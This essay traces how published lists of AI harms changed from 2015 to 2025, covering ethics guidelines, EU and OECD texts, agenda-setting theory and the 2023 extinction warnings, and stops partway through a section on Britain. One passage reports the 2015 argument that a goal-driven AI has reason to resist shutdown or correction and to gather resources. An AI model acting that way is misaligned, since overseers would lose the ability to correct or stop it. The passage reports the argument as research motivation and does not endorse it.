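# How public lists of AI harms changed between 2015 and 2025, and why

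## What is an AI harm list, and how can a change in one be explained?

An AI harm list is a published text that names kinds of harm artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. Some have numbered entries, while others are speeches or declarations that mention four or five dangers in a paragraph. Governments, international bodies, companies, researchers and campaigners publish them. Officials use them when deciding what to regulate, and companies use them when deciding what to test for.

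Ethics codes of the late 2010s focused on discrimination, privacy and automated decisions that nobody could explain. From 2023, government texts also listed AI helping people make biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. By 2025, some governments had dropped or renamed harms they had listed earlier. These changes have three familiar explanations: AI systems became more capable, well-known incidents alarmed people, and organised advocates pressed their case. A fourth is that new governments took office with different priorities.

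### The kinds of list

The purpose of a text decides a good part of what it names.

| Kind of list | What it is for | Effect on the harms it names |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Winning attention for a few priorities | Very few harms; order and emphasis count for a lot |
| Declaration | Recording what several governments can agree on | General wording; a harm may drop out if one signatory objects |
| Ethics principles | Stating how developers and users ought to behave | Harms often appear as the reverse of a value, such as "fairness" |
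| Law | Forbidding or regulating conduct | Mostly harms that a regulator or court can act on, with exact definitions |
| Government risk framework | Helping organisations find and manage risks | Long and broad, often without a ranking |
| Company framework | Limiting what customers do, or deciding whether a model is safe to release | Depends on which of these two jobs the document does |
| Expert survey | Measuring what specialists believe | The survey's designers choose most of the options |

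Company frameworks cause the most confusion. An acceptable use policy tells customers what they may not do with a model. A frontier safety framework sets out which severe risks a company tests its most capable models for, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Frameworks on catastrophic risk deliberately leave out discrimination, so comparing one with a 2019 ethics code is weak evidence of whether concern about discrimination faded. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a taxonomy of 314 risk categories from eight government and 16 company policies, omits the companies' scaling policies (an early form of frontier safety framework) because they guide decisions about releasing a model, while the taxonomy compares rules that forbid particular uses.

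Comparisons are safest between two editions of one text, or between two texts of the same kind from the same body. Lists from different bodies can differ because of local law. In *AIR 2024*, the policies of the Chinese developer DeepSeek cover more categories than any other company's. DeepSeek was also the only developer in the sample that served the European Union, the United States and China, and its entries include "subverting state power", which reflects Chinese censorship more than any danger specific to AI. Lists also differ in their level of detail, since government texts tend to name broad social risks, while company policies name specific items such as the promotion of self-harm.

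### Membership, rank, share and wording

Membership is whether a harm is on a list. Rank is how high it is on the list, and share is how much of the text it takes up, measured in entries or words. Wording is the name used for it in the text.

Suppose that a text from 2019 names five harms, with discrimination first, and a text from 2023 names twelve, with discrimination fourth. Discrimination is still on the list, but its share of the entries has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and its rank has fallen too. Now suppose that the later text replaces "discrimination" with "unequal performance across groups". This change may matter most, because the new term describes a fault that an engineer can measure and repair rather than a wrong for which somebody may be liable.

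Membership and share can differ widely in real lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 777 risks from 43 published classifications and sorted them into 23 subdomains. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents but made up 8% of the risks. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, counted together, appeared in 54% of the documents but made up 5% of the risks. Both subjects would look marginal if judged by share alone.

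Slattery and colleagues also found that the fullest document covered 16 of the 23 subdomains, and the average was seven. It is therefore common for a list to leave out a harm, and the omission is weak evidence that a body changed its mind unless the same body had named the harm before.

Share is also a weak measure because it depends on how finely the writers divide a subject. Splitting cyberattack into malware, phishing and attacks on power grids triples its number of entries, even if the writers are no more worried about it. Writers can also drop a harm from one kind of list because it now appears in another. For example, once a law forbids a discriminatory use of AI, people drafting the next declaration may feel less need to mention it.

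### The harm categories

The comparisons use twelve harm categories.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision |
| Accidents | Injury or damage when a system fails in ordinary use, as in a self-driving car crash |
| Job loss | Work that AI takes over, and worse conditions in the work that remains |
| Discrimination | Worse treatment or worse results for some groups of people |
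| Privacy and surveillance | Exposure of personal data; tracking by states or companies |
| Misinformation and manipulation | False content, impersonation and fraud, and efforts to steer beliefs or votes |
| Cyberattack | AI that helps people break into or disable computer systems |
| CBRN | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Loss of control and extinction | AI systems acting outside human control, with no clear way to regain it; the end of humanity |
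| Concentration of power | A few companies, states or people gaining control or wealth through AI |
| Environment | The energy, water and materials that AI consumes |
| Harm to children and users' mental health | Sexual images of children, encouragement of self-harm, emotional dependence on chatbots |

Present harms are those that AI in use has already caused in documented cases, such as discrimination, privacy loss and fraud. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects.

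Other ways of grouping the harms would hide some of the changes. Slattery and colleagues, for example, put autonomous weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks in one subdomain. That works well for a catalogue but is awkward for a history, because writers could stop mentioning autonomous weapons and start mentioning biological ones without changing the subdomain's total.

### How problems reach an agenda

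Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get the attention of the public or government and others do not. Researchers developed its main theories by studying older subjects, such as pollution and poverty, and the theories apply unevenly to AI.

John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, from 1984, is one of the most widely used frameworks for explaining policy change. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. Kingdon described three streams that run in parallel. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups. Now and then a "policy window" opens, perhaps after a disaster or an election.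 A policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and money in getting a change, then uses the window to join a problem to a proposal that suits the politics of the day.

Later scholars divided this into two steps, as Signé (2026) recounts in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. A problem first gets onto the agenda, and then separate bargaining decides whether a measure passes. The division is useful for harm lists because naming a harm in a speech commits nobody to a remedy, so a harm can appear in speeches years before it reaches a law, or never reach one. Signé also describes Knaggård's "problem broker", who works to have a problem recognised and leaves the solution to others. A campaigner who wants one more risk in a summit declaration fits that description.

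The concepts in Kingdon's framework are hard to measure. DeLeo and colleagues cite a review of the field which found that analysts used the same terms but did not share definitions, so a historian can retell almost any change as three streams meeting. The framework is therefore better for describing a change than for testing why it happened.

Focusing events are easier to test. Kingdon used the term for disasters, but also for powerful symbols and even for a policymaker's own experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* follows the narrower sense, which covers only events that are sudden, rare and harmful. Not all of these events have an effect. According to Signé, Birkland's earlier work found that the effect depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups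 are ready to use the event. For example, scientists had already explained global warming, but their warnings drew little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

Paul Sabatier's theory emphasises those organised groups. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith (1993) define an advocacy coalition as officials, interest-group leaders, researchers and others who share basic values and a view of what causes a problem, and who coordinate their work over time. Coalitions compete to have their answer adopted. Sabatier meant the theory for periods of a decade or more, so it is a poor guide to events in any one month but a reasonable fit for the years from 2015 to 2025.

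Anthony Downs was interested in why attention fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in American public opinion, with five stages:

1. A bad condition exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. The public discovers the problem with alarm, and is confident of solving it quickly.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
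4. Interest declines as people grow discouraged, threatened or bored.
5. The problem enters a long twilight with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that conditions are usually worse in the first stage than by the time the public takes an interest, so attention is a bad measure of how serious a problem is. Agencies and programmes set up during the excitement tend to outlive it. If that holds for AI, a harm could fade from speeches but remain in laws and risk frameworks for years. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a study of Downs's idea, found that organisational activity peaked with public concern or immediately after it, so there should also be little delay between the two at the start of the cycle.

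Downs's cycle fits some AI harms better than others. It applies to problems that are no longer exciting and that hurt a minority while the arrangements causing them benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Discrimination by a hiring program fits this description closely, but human extinction does not, because it would kill everyone and has not happened.

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. Each public arena, such as a newspaper or a legislature, has a limited "carrying capacity", so problems compete for room in it and need fresh drama to stay. In Geels and Penna's (2015) summary of the model, a few problems become famous, more hold some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and most stay on the margins. The implication for harm lists depends on the length of the document. A ten-minute speech has room for perhaps four harms,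 so a new one probably displaces an old one, while a taxonomy with 314 categories has room for nearly any harm. If some harms crowd out others, this should be clearest in speeches and short declarations. In long documents, it should affect how harms are ranked and how much space each gets before it affects which harms are included.

### What each explanation predicts

If growth in capability explains changes in the lists, a harm should be added soon after AI systems become able to cause it, or after tests show that they are close. Writers who have little else in common should add it at about the same time, because they all have access to the same models. The wording should also become more technical, with general phrases about misuse replaced by named tasks, such as correcting a faulty laboratory procedure. A harm that entered the lists long before any system could cause it, or left them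 while systems were still getting better at it, would count against this explanation. Drafters may also name a harm because they expect it within five years. Capability can still explain that change, but this requires evidence that they had particular results or forecasts in mind, because otherwise the explanation would fit any date.

Changes caused by an incident should be narrower. They should come within months, be strongest in the country or industry where the incident happened, and include details of the case in the new wording. Evidence against this explanation would be a harm that was already listed before its famous incident, or a notorious incident after which no list changed. Extinction is a hard case because it can't happen before it is listed; at most, a lesser event could stand in for it. Whether an event counts also depends on how "focusing event" is defined. The release of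 ChatGPT in November 2022 was sudden and famous, so it might qualify under Kingdon's broad definition. It doesn't qualify under the narrower one because a product launch is not in itself a harm, so its effects belong under the capability explanation.

If advocacy explains a change, the new phrase should appear first in a coalition's open letters, reports or testimony and later in official texts, with meetings, appointments or funding connecting the two. Change should also come sooner where the coalition has access to the drafters, whatever the state of the technology. Companies count as advocates here. Signé reports that Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology firms act as "super policy entrepreneurs", raising some issues, such as the regulation of generative AI, above others, such as AI ethics. General public worry may have less effect than organised advocacy. A study by Schiff,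 which Signé also reviews, found that public attention on social media influenced the agenda of the US Congress when it concerned the economic side of AI, but not when it concerned ethics. The advocacy explanation would be weaker if official wording came before the campaign's, or if well-funded campaigns with good access repeatedly failed to change official texts.

If a change of government caused a list to change, the change should be abrupt and happen at a known date in one country, with no new technology or incident that could explain it. Words that one party associates with its opponents should be removed first, even if the duties they describe remain. This explanation is less likely if the revision began under the previous government, or if countries with no change of government made the same revision at the same time. International declarations are a weaker test, because a single new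 government can block a phrase that all the others would have kept.

These causes can also act together, and timing alone will not always show which one changed a list. A striking new model may alarm campaigners and ministers in the same week. The campaigners publish first because they don't need clearance, so the official text looks like a copy of theirs even though both were reactions to the model. It helps to compare harms that became feasible at about the same time but had unequal backing. Suppose AI became useful for fraud and for work on dangerous viruses in the same year, but only the virus risk had a well-connected coalition campaigning about it. Capability alone would put both on the lists. If a list included only the virus risk, that would suggest the coalition had influenced it, unless the list's writers judged a pandemic to be the worse prospect. Their drafts could help show which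 explanation is right.

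## What did the lists name from 2015 to 2021?

In 2015 AI researchers and American civil rights groups had mostly different worries about AI. The researchers wrote about lost jobs, autonomous weapons and machines that people might one day be unable to control. The civil rights groups wrote about discrimination in lending and hiring, and usually called the technology "big data". By 2019 most official lists looked much more like the civil rights groups' list, with transparency and privacy added. The worry about uncontrollable machines had shrunk to a paragraph or disappeared.

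### The first general lists, 2015 to 2017

Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January that leading AI researchers had signed a call for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), names no harm and refers to the dangers only as "pitfalls". The institute, founded in 2014, campaigns against large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The letter's signatories ranged from Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligence. Some of them would probably not have signed a more specific letter.

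Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), the research agenda attached to the letter, lists the harms. The US government published its first general list in October 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), after five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for comments. In January 2017, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

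| List | Superintelligence | Jobs | Weapons | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, January 2015 | Second half of the agenda | First topic | Open questions about a ban | No mention of biased decisions by AI |
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Named, then set aside | One page, with a second report to follow | Two pages; no ban | Two pages and two recommendations |
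| Obama interview, October 2016 | A long way off | The main worry | Hackers reaching nuclear weapons | Lack of diversity among developers |
| Future of Life Institute, January 2017 | Five principles, placed last | "Shared prosperity" | Avoid an arms race | No principle |

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was on all four lists. Russell and colleagues did not predict it, but argued that its probability was more than negligible and so justified some research, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also explained how control might fail. A system that picks the actions most likely to complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including shutdown or a change of task, and to gather resources, which help with almost any task. Their agenda therefore proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction.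 Its most alarming sentence, about superintelligences that could threaten humanity, is quoted from a Stanford University study. It follows a quotation from a 2008–09 panel of AI scientists who mostly doubted that an "intelligence explosion" would happen.

The White House council described the danger more bluntly, as a scenario in which humans lose control of their destiny or die out, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It expected general AI, able to match a person at any mental task, to be at least decades away. It also argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and fund research on the longer term. This argument holds only if present and future dangers have the same remedies. Better testing may help with both, but a rule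 against biased sentencing software would not stop a system from resisting shutdown.

Obama held a similar view. According to Dice's *Obama Talks Artificial Intelligence, Jobs* (2016), he joked about *The Matrix* and said that science advisers thought such machines were still fairly distant. On security, he was more immediately worried about misuse. In the interview, he imagined an algorithm whose only job was to get hold of nuclear codes and launch missiles, and said he had told national security staff to worry less about machines taking over than about hostile people breaking into systems.

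Five of the 23 Asilomar principles, about 22%, dealt with superintelligence and related questions, and one of these called for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Each principle had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), though participants differed in emphasis. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on AI's abilities, but he disliked the hint that superhuman AI was coming soon. He was much more worried about job loss or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people.

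Job loss was the least controversial harm of the period. It comes first in the 2015 agenda, which also says that the losses might fall unequally by race, class and gender. In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President devoted a report to it, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which gives estimates ranging from 9% to 47% of jobs under threat over the next decade or two. The estimates differ largely because the higher one treats each occupation as either fully automatable or not, while the lower one looks at the separate tasks within a job, and most jobs include some that are hard to automate. For comparison, about 6% of American jobs disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, while slightly more appear elsewhere.

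The December report was more definite about who would lose. It said the threatened jobs were mostly those of lower-paid and less educated workers, so automation would probably hold down their wages and increase inequality. Obama made the same points in the *Wired* interview, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence*. The Asilomar principles recast this harm as a value, that AI's economic benefits should be shared broadly, and do not mention unemployment.

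Opinions differed most over weapons. The 2015 agenda raised the questions of whether a ban on autonomous weapons could define autonomy precisely and whether anyone could enforce it. Six months later the same institute, the Future of Life Institute, campaigned for a ban. Its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) excludes remotely piloted drones from the proposed ban because people still choose their targets. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported that more than 3,000 AI researchers and related professionals had signed the letter when it came out on 28 July, including Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind.

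The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no rare materials, so every major military power could mass-produce them once an arms race began. They would then reach the black market, and terrorists, dictators and warlords could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. The signatories also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against their whole field. They mentioned chemical and biological weapons in the letter only as examples of weapons that scientists had helped to prohibit, not as weapons that AI might help people make.

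The White House council did not support a ban. It pointed out that American weapons had included some autonomy for decades, and argued that greater precision could reduce civilian deaths. A 2012 Defense Department directive already required senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The council recommended a single government-wide policy consistent with humanitarian law. The Asilomar principle on weapons is also weaker than the 2015 letter, because it opposes an arms race without mentioning a ban. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN convention on conventional weapons, and the subject later dropped out of many general AI lists.

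### How bias reached the AI lists

Discrimination came onto the government's list through its work on big data, and there is unusually direct evidence that advocates helped to put it there. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014) describes a 90-day review that consulted civil rights groups along with companies, academics and privacy advocates. During the review, a coalition of civil rights and media justice groups published a set of civil rights principles for big data. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *In Interim Report, White House Emphasizes Civil Rights Implications of Big Data* (2015), the White House acknowledged that these principles had informed its review. John Podesta, the presidential counsellor who led the review, described the possibility that big data could get round long-standing civil rights protections as a "novel finding".

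Another White House report, in May 2016, was entirely about this harm. Its case studies covered credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016). Nextgov's *White House* (2016) repeats a hiring example from the report. An employer's software learns that people who live near the office stay in the job longer, so it marks down applicants who live further away. Where neighbourhoods differ by race or income, the software favours some groups, although nobody programmed it to use either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* divides the report's concerns into problems with an algorithm's input data and problems with how the algorithm works.

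In its general report five months later, the council brought these concerns into an AI list, noting that the administration had raised the same ones about big data. It cited recent scandals over racially biased risk scores in courts and offensive photo captions. It also explained how bias can arise even with good data and well-meaning developers, using an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. In his example, a program that learns to spot false names on a website learns that invented first names are often unique. An ethnic group with its own naming customs will also have many names that appear only once in the data if the group is small, so the program wrongly rejects its members more often. The council recommended that federal agencies check the fairness of systems that make important decisions about individuals, and that they review grants that pay for such systems in state and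 local government.

The Asilomar participants met three months after this and adopted no principle on bias or discrimination. The closest principles were that AI should respect rights and cultural diversity, and that there should be an explanation when AI takes part in a court's decision. Hibbard (2017) complained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the transparency principles were much too narrow because they applied only to court decisions and to cases where AI had already caused harm. Bias was not yet a standard item on AI harm lists, even among people who worked on AI's dangers professionally.

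Loss of control was a growing fear in *New York Times* coverage of AI just before it became marginal in official lists. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 30 years of the newspaper's articles, up to 2016. They paid crowd workers to label each passage that mentioned AI as optimistic or pessimistic, and to mark specific hopes and fears. Coverage rose sharply after 2009, and optimistic passages outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout. Fears about loss of control, ethical problems and damage to work all became more common in the later years. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, highlight the growing concern about loss of control and the growing hope for benefits in areas such as health care.

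### The standard list of 2018 to 2021

From 2018 the lists multiplied and became more alike. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 30 national or regional strategies published after it. Companies, professional bodies and campaign groups also wrote ethics principles, and soon there were enough for researchers to review.

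Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, searched systematically for guidelines and found 84, most of which had appeared after 2016. They coded the principles in these documents by hand. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, chose 36 prominent documents and sorted their principles into eight themes. Five subjects were common in both reviews.

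| Subject | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

The higher figures in the second review partly reflect its method. Fjeld and colleagues picked well-known texts, which tend to be longer and more complete, and used broad themes. A document counted as covering privacy if it mentioned any one of several things, such as consent or the right to have data erased. The fairness theme includes sharing the benefits of AI, so even the Asilomar principles count towards that theme's 100%. The review by Jobin and colleagues is a better guide to how common each principle was, and no principle appeared in all 84 of its documents. Their sample leaned towards rich countries, and more than a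 third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

Each value on this list corresponds to a harm that an automated decision could cause. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant may suspect discrimination (fairness) or the use of personal data without permission (privacy). Without an explanation (transparency), the applicant cannot check either suspicion, and without a responsible person or body (accountability), the applicant has nobody to complain to. These connections help to explain why drafters so often listed the four values together.

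They also had several other sources of support. Banks, employers and courts were already using software of this kind. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from May 2018, gave people rights over their data and over some automated decisions. Computer scientists were developing ways to measure unfairness, and in 2018 they held the first conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Drafters could also cite the well-known scandals of 2016 to 2018 as examples.

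*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) reviewed 22 guidelines and found that about 80% covered accountability, privacy or fairness. Hagendorff suggested that these topics were common because engineers already had technical fixes for them, or could hope to develop them. For example, a company can add noise to a dataset to protect privacy, or adjust a model until its error rates are similar across groups. Harms that need a political answer appeared less often. The guidelines rarely or never discussed the political abuse of AI, the lack of diversity among its developers, or the hidden social and environmental harms of building it. They also mostly left out existential threats and malevolent general AI.

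The fixes explain part of the pattern, but not why so few documents mentioned the environment. Energy use is easier to measure than fairness, and engineers know how to reduce it, yet only 14 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed mentioned sustainability. Perhaps no group that pressed for AI principles at the time had made energy its main concern.

American federal documents also gave more attention to problems with practical solutions. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 of them from 2016 to 2020. Privacy, transparency and trust received considerable attention, while fairness, inequality and human rights received somewhat less. Schiff suggests that privacy received attention because its problems seemed technically fixable, and that measures against inequality clashed with American political values and with the goal of promoting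 innovation. Officials often justified ethical measures on the commercial grounds that consumers would be more willing to adopt AI they trusted. Many documents named an ethical problem in general terms and proposed no specific solution.

Companies were even slower to recognize AI harms. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 McKinsey survey in which businesses paid comparatively little attention to fairness. Fewer companies considered privacy a relevant risk than in 2019, even though most published principles now included it.

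### The European expert group's two texts

The European Union's ethics guidelines had a public draft, so readers can see how the list changed. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, with 52 members from business, universities and civil society. The group published its draft in December 2018 and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019.

The draft's main list had ten requirements for trustworthy AI, including privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and accountability. The final text has seven. Most of the reduction came from merging entries, but the final text also added "societal and environmental well-being", which put the environment on the main list for the first time.

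A separate section of the draft set out five "critical concerns":

1. identifying people without their consent
2. AI systems that hide the fact that they are not human
3. scoring citizens on a mass scale, in conflict with their fundamental rights
4. lethal autonomous weapons
5. possible longer-term concerns, including artificial consciousness and general AI that improves itself without supervision

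The members had not agreed on how serious these concerns were, and the draft asked the public to comment on this. The final text kept all five subjects but cut most of the content on the fifth, longer-term concerns. That paragraph now recommended regular assessment of unlikely, high-impact developments without saying what they might be. Superintelligence and general AI moved to a footnote, which added that many people considered them unrealistic.

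Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, attacked the final text in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day it came out, in an article titled *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He counted only four ethicists in the group. Metzinger had spent months working with a colleague on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their proposals included lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, first asked to remove the word "non-negotiable", and industry representatives and some other members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether.

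The Commission presents the final guidelines as a revision of the draft after an open consultation, which drew more than 500 comments. The two accounts could both be true, because they concern different stages. The December draft already used the milder phrase "critical concerns", so the argument over "red lines" must have come before the consultation. Comparing the published versions shows that the long-term concerns became vaguer after the consultation, but not who won the earlier argument or how.

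Some of the red lines reappeared in other documents. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. These recommendations were about what governments should do, whereas the guidelines were mainly for organisations that develop and use AI. The group had not softened its position on social scoring, though the guidelines alone give that impression.

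### From principles to law

Governments adopted the standard list together in May 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, agreed a set of AI principles with 42 countries. The five principles for AI itself are:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness, which includes privacy and non-discrimination
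- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, drew on these principles for its own the following month. Job loss appears in a separate set of recommendations to governments, which discusses it in terms of training and support for workers. There is no entry for autonomous weapons or superintelligence.

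The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, turned the standard list into legal duties. It sorted uses of AI into four tiers of risk:

1. **Unacceptable risk.** The proposal prohibited harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities. It also banned live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions.
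2. **High risk.** Providers would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. This tier covered AI in hiring, education, credit, policing, border control, courts and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices.
3. **Limited risk.** Users would have to know when they were dealing with a chatbot, an emotion recognition system or a deepfake.
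4. **Minimal risk.** Everything else, such as spam filters, would face no new duties.

The tiers depend on what a system is for. A hiring program is high-risk because of the decision it is used to make, however simple the software. This approach works well for discrimination, which happens to a particular person in a particular setting, but poorly for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The 2021 proposal had no special rules for these models. It also excluded systems developed or used only for military purposes, which left autonomous weapons off the list.

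The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, is the longest intergovernmental list of the period. Adopted by 193 member states in November 2021, it has ten principles and eleven policy areas. It includes all the familiar values, but also gives whole policy areas to gender, culture and the environment, which had been a minority concern two years earlier. It rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and states that people should not as a rule hand life-and-death decisions to machines. None of the principles or policy areas is about human extinction.

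### Misuse and the leader's speech

In February 2018, a separate report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), covered deliberate misuse. Its 26 authors came from universities, campaign groups and the AI developer OpenAI. They looked about five years ahead and divided the threats into three domains. Digital threats included automated hacking and emails tailored to deceive a particular person. Physical threats included attacks with drones or hijacked vehicles, and political threats included fake videos, targeted propaganda and mass surveillance. Biological weapons were not one of the domains. The report expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and some new ones possible.

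The 2018 report named several dangers that governments would later take very seriously, but it had little visible effect on the principles published over the next three years. The OECD principles mention misuse briefly, as one of the conditions under which a system should remain safe. Ethics codes told developers and users how to behave well, and criminals would not follow them. The report instead addressed researchers, and recommended that they consider, before publishing, how others might misuse their work.

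Political leaders did not have to follow the standard list. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, spoke about technology at the UN General Assembly in September 2019. He began with surveillance, describing homes and cities full of connected devices that gather data on everyone, and warned that authoritarian states could use it to watch their citizens around the clock. He then questioned whether algorithms should decide who gets a mortgage, insurance or medical treatment, a concern close to the fairness and accountability principles in the ethics codes. He raised extinction as a joke, asking whether AI would bring robots that look after old people or "pink-eyed terminators" that travel back in time to wipe out humanity.

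## How did extinction and catastrophic misuse enter government lists in 2023?

In September 2023, four years after Johnson's joke about terminators, the president of the European Commission quoted a warning about human extinction to the European Parliament. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the same sentence in October. Most official texts of 2023 were more cautious and named two narrower dangers: loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most of these texts also kept discrimination, privacy and misinformation on their lists.

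### From open letters to leaders' speeches

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The European Commission's research service counted 293,729 mainstream news articles about generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025, with early peaks in January and May 2023 (JRC, 2025). Politicians therefore heard that year's warnings while many voters were trying a chatbot for the first time.

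The first warning, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood information channels with propaganda. It also predicted that AI would disrupt the economy and democracy. It did not mention discrimination, privacy, cyberattacks or biological weapons. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

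On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement about a single harm from AI: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which called it crucial to deal with harms that people already felt, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned misinformation and malicious use. Politicians later quoted the statement without these additions. Because it did not specify how extinction would happen, people who feared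 an engineered virus and people who feared an uncontrollable machine could both sign it.

In July, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They agreed to test their models for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks, and to support research on bias and privacy. Biological misuse was in a White House document three months before Sunak spoke about it.

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full and named no other harm in her passage on AI. Just before that passage, she mentioned disinformation and threats to privacy as problems of the internet, and an earlier passage on employment briefly mentioned "new challenges stemming from AI". She proposed adopting the AI Act quickly, setting up a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and letting start-ups use Europe's supercomputers.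 The Act was her main remedy, but it had little to do with extinction, since its original draft dealt with matters such as hiring software and facial recognition.

Sunak's speech at the Royal Society on 26 October was more specific. In Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the dangers come in this order:

1. chemical and biological weapons, which AI could make easier to build
2. terrorists using AI to spread fear and destruction
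3. criminals using it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse
4. humanity losing control of AI completely, through "super intelligence"

He quoted the extinction statement after the fourth item. He called that danger unlikely, said nobody needed to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act even on an uncertain warning, especially one from the developers themselves. The 2015 research agenda had used fire insurance to make a similar point.

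Sunak mentioned bias only later, as one of the "social harms" that a new AI Safety Institute would study, and he did not list job loss or privacy as dangers. Some experts objected that he was still putting speculative risks ahead of real harms, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*.

### Britain in March and in October

Britain is a useful test because Sunak was prime minister throughout 2023. A change of government cannot explain why its lists changed that year.

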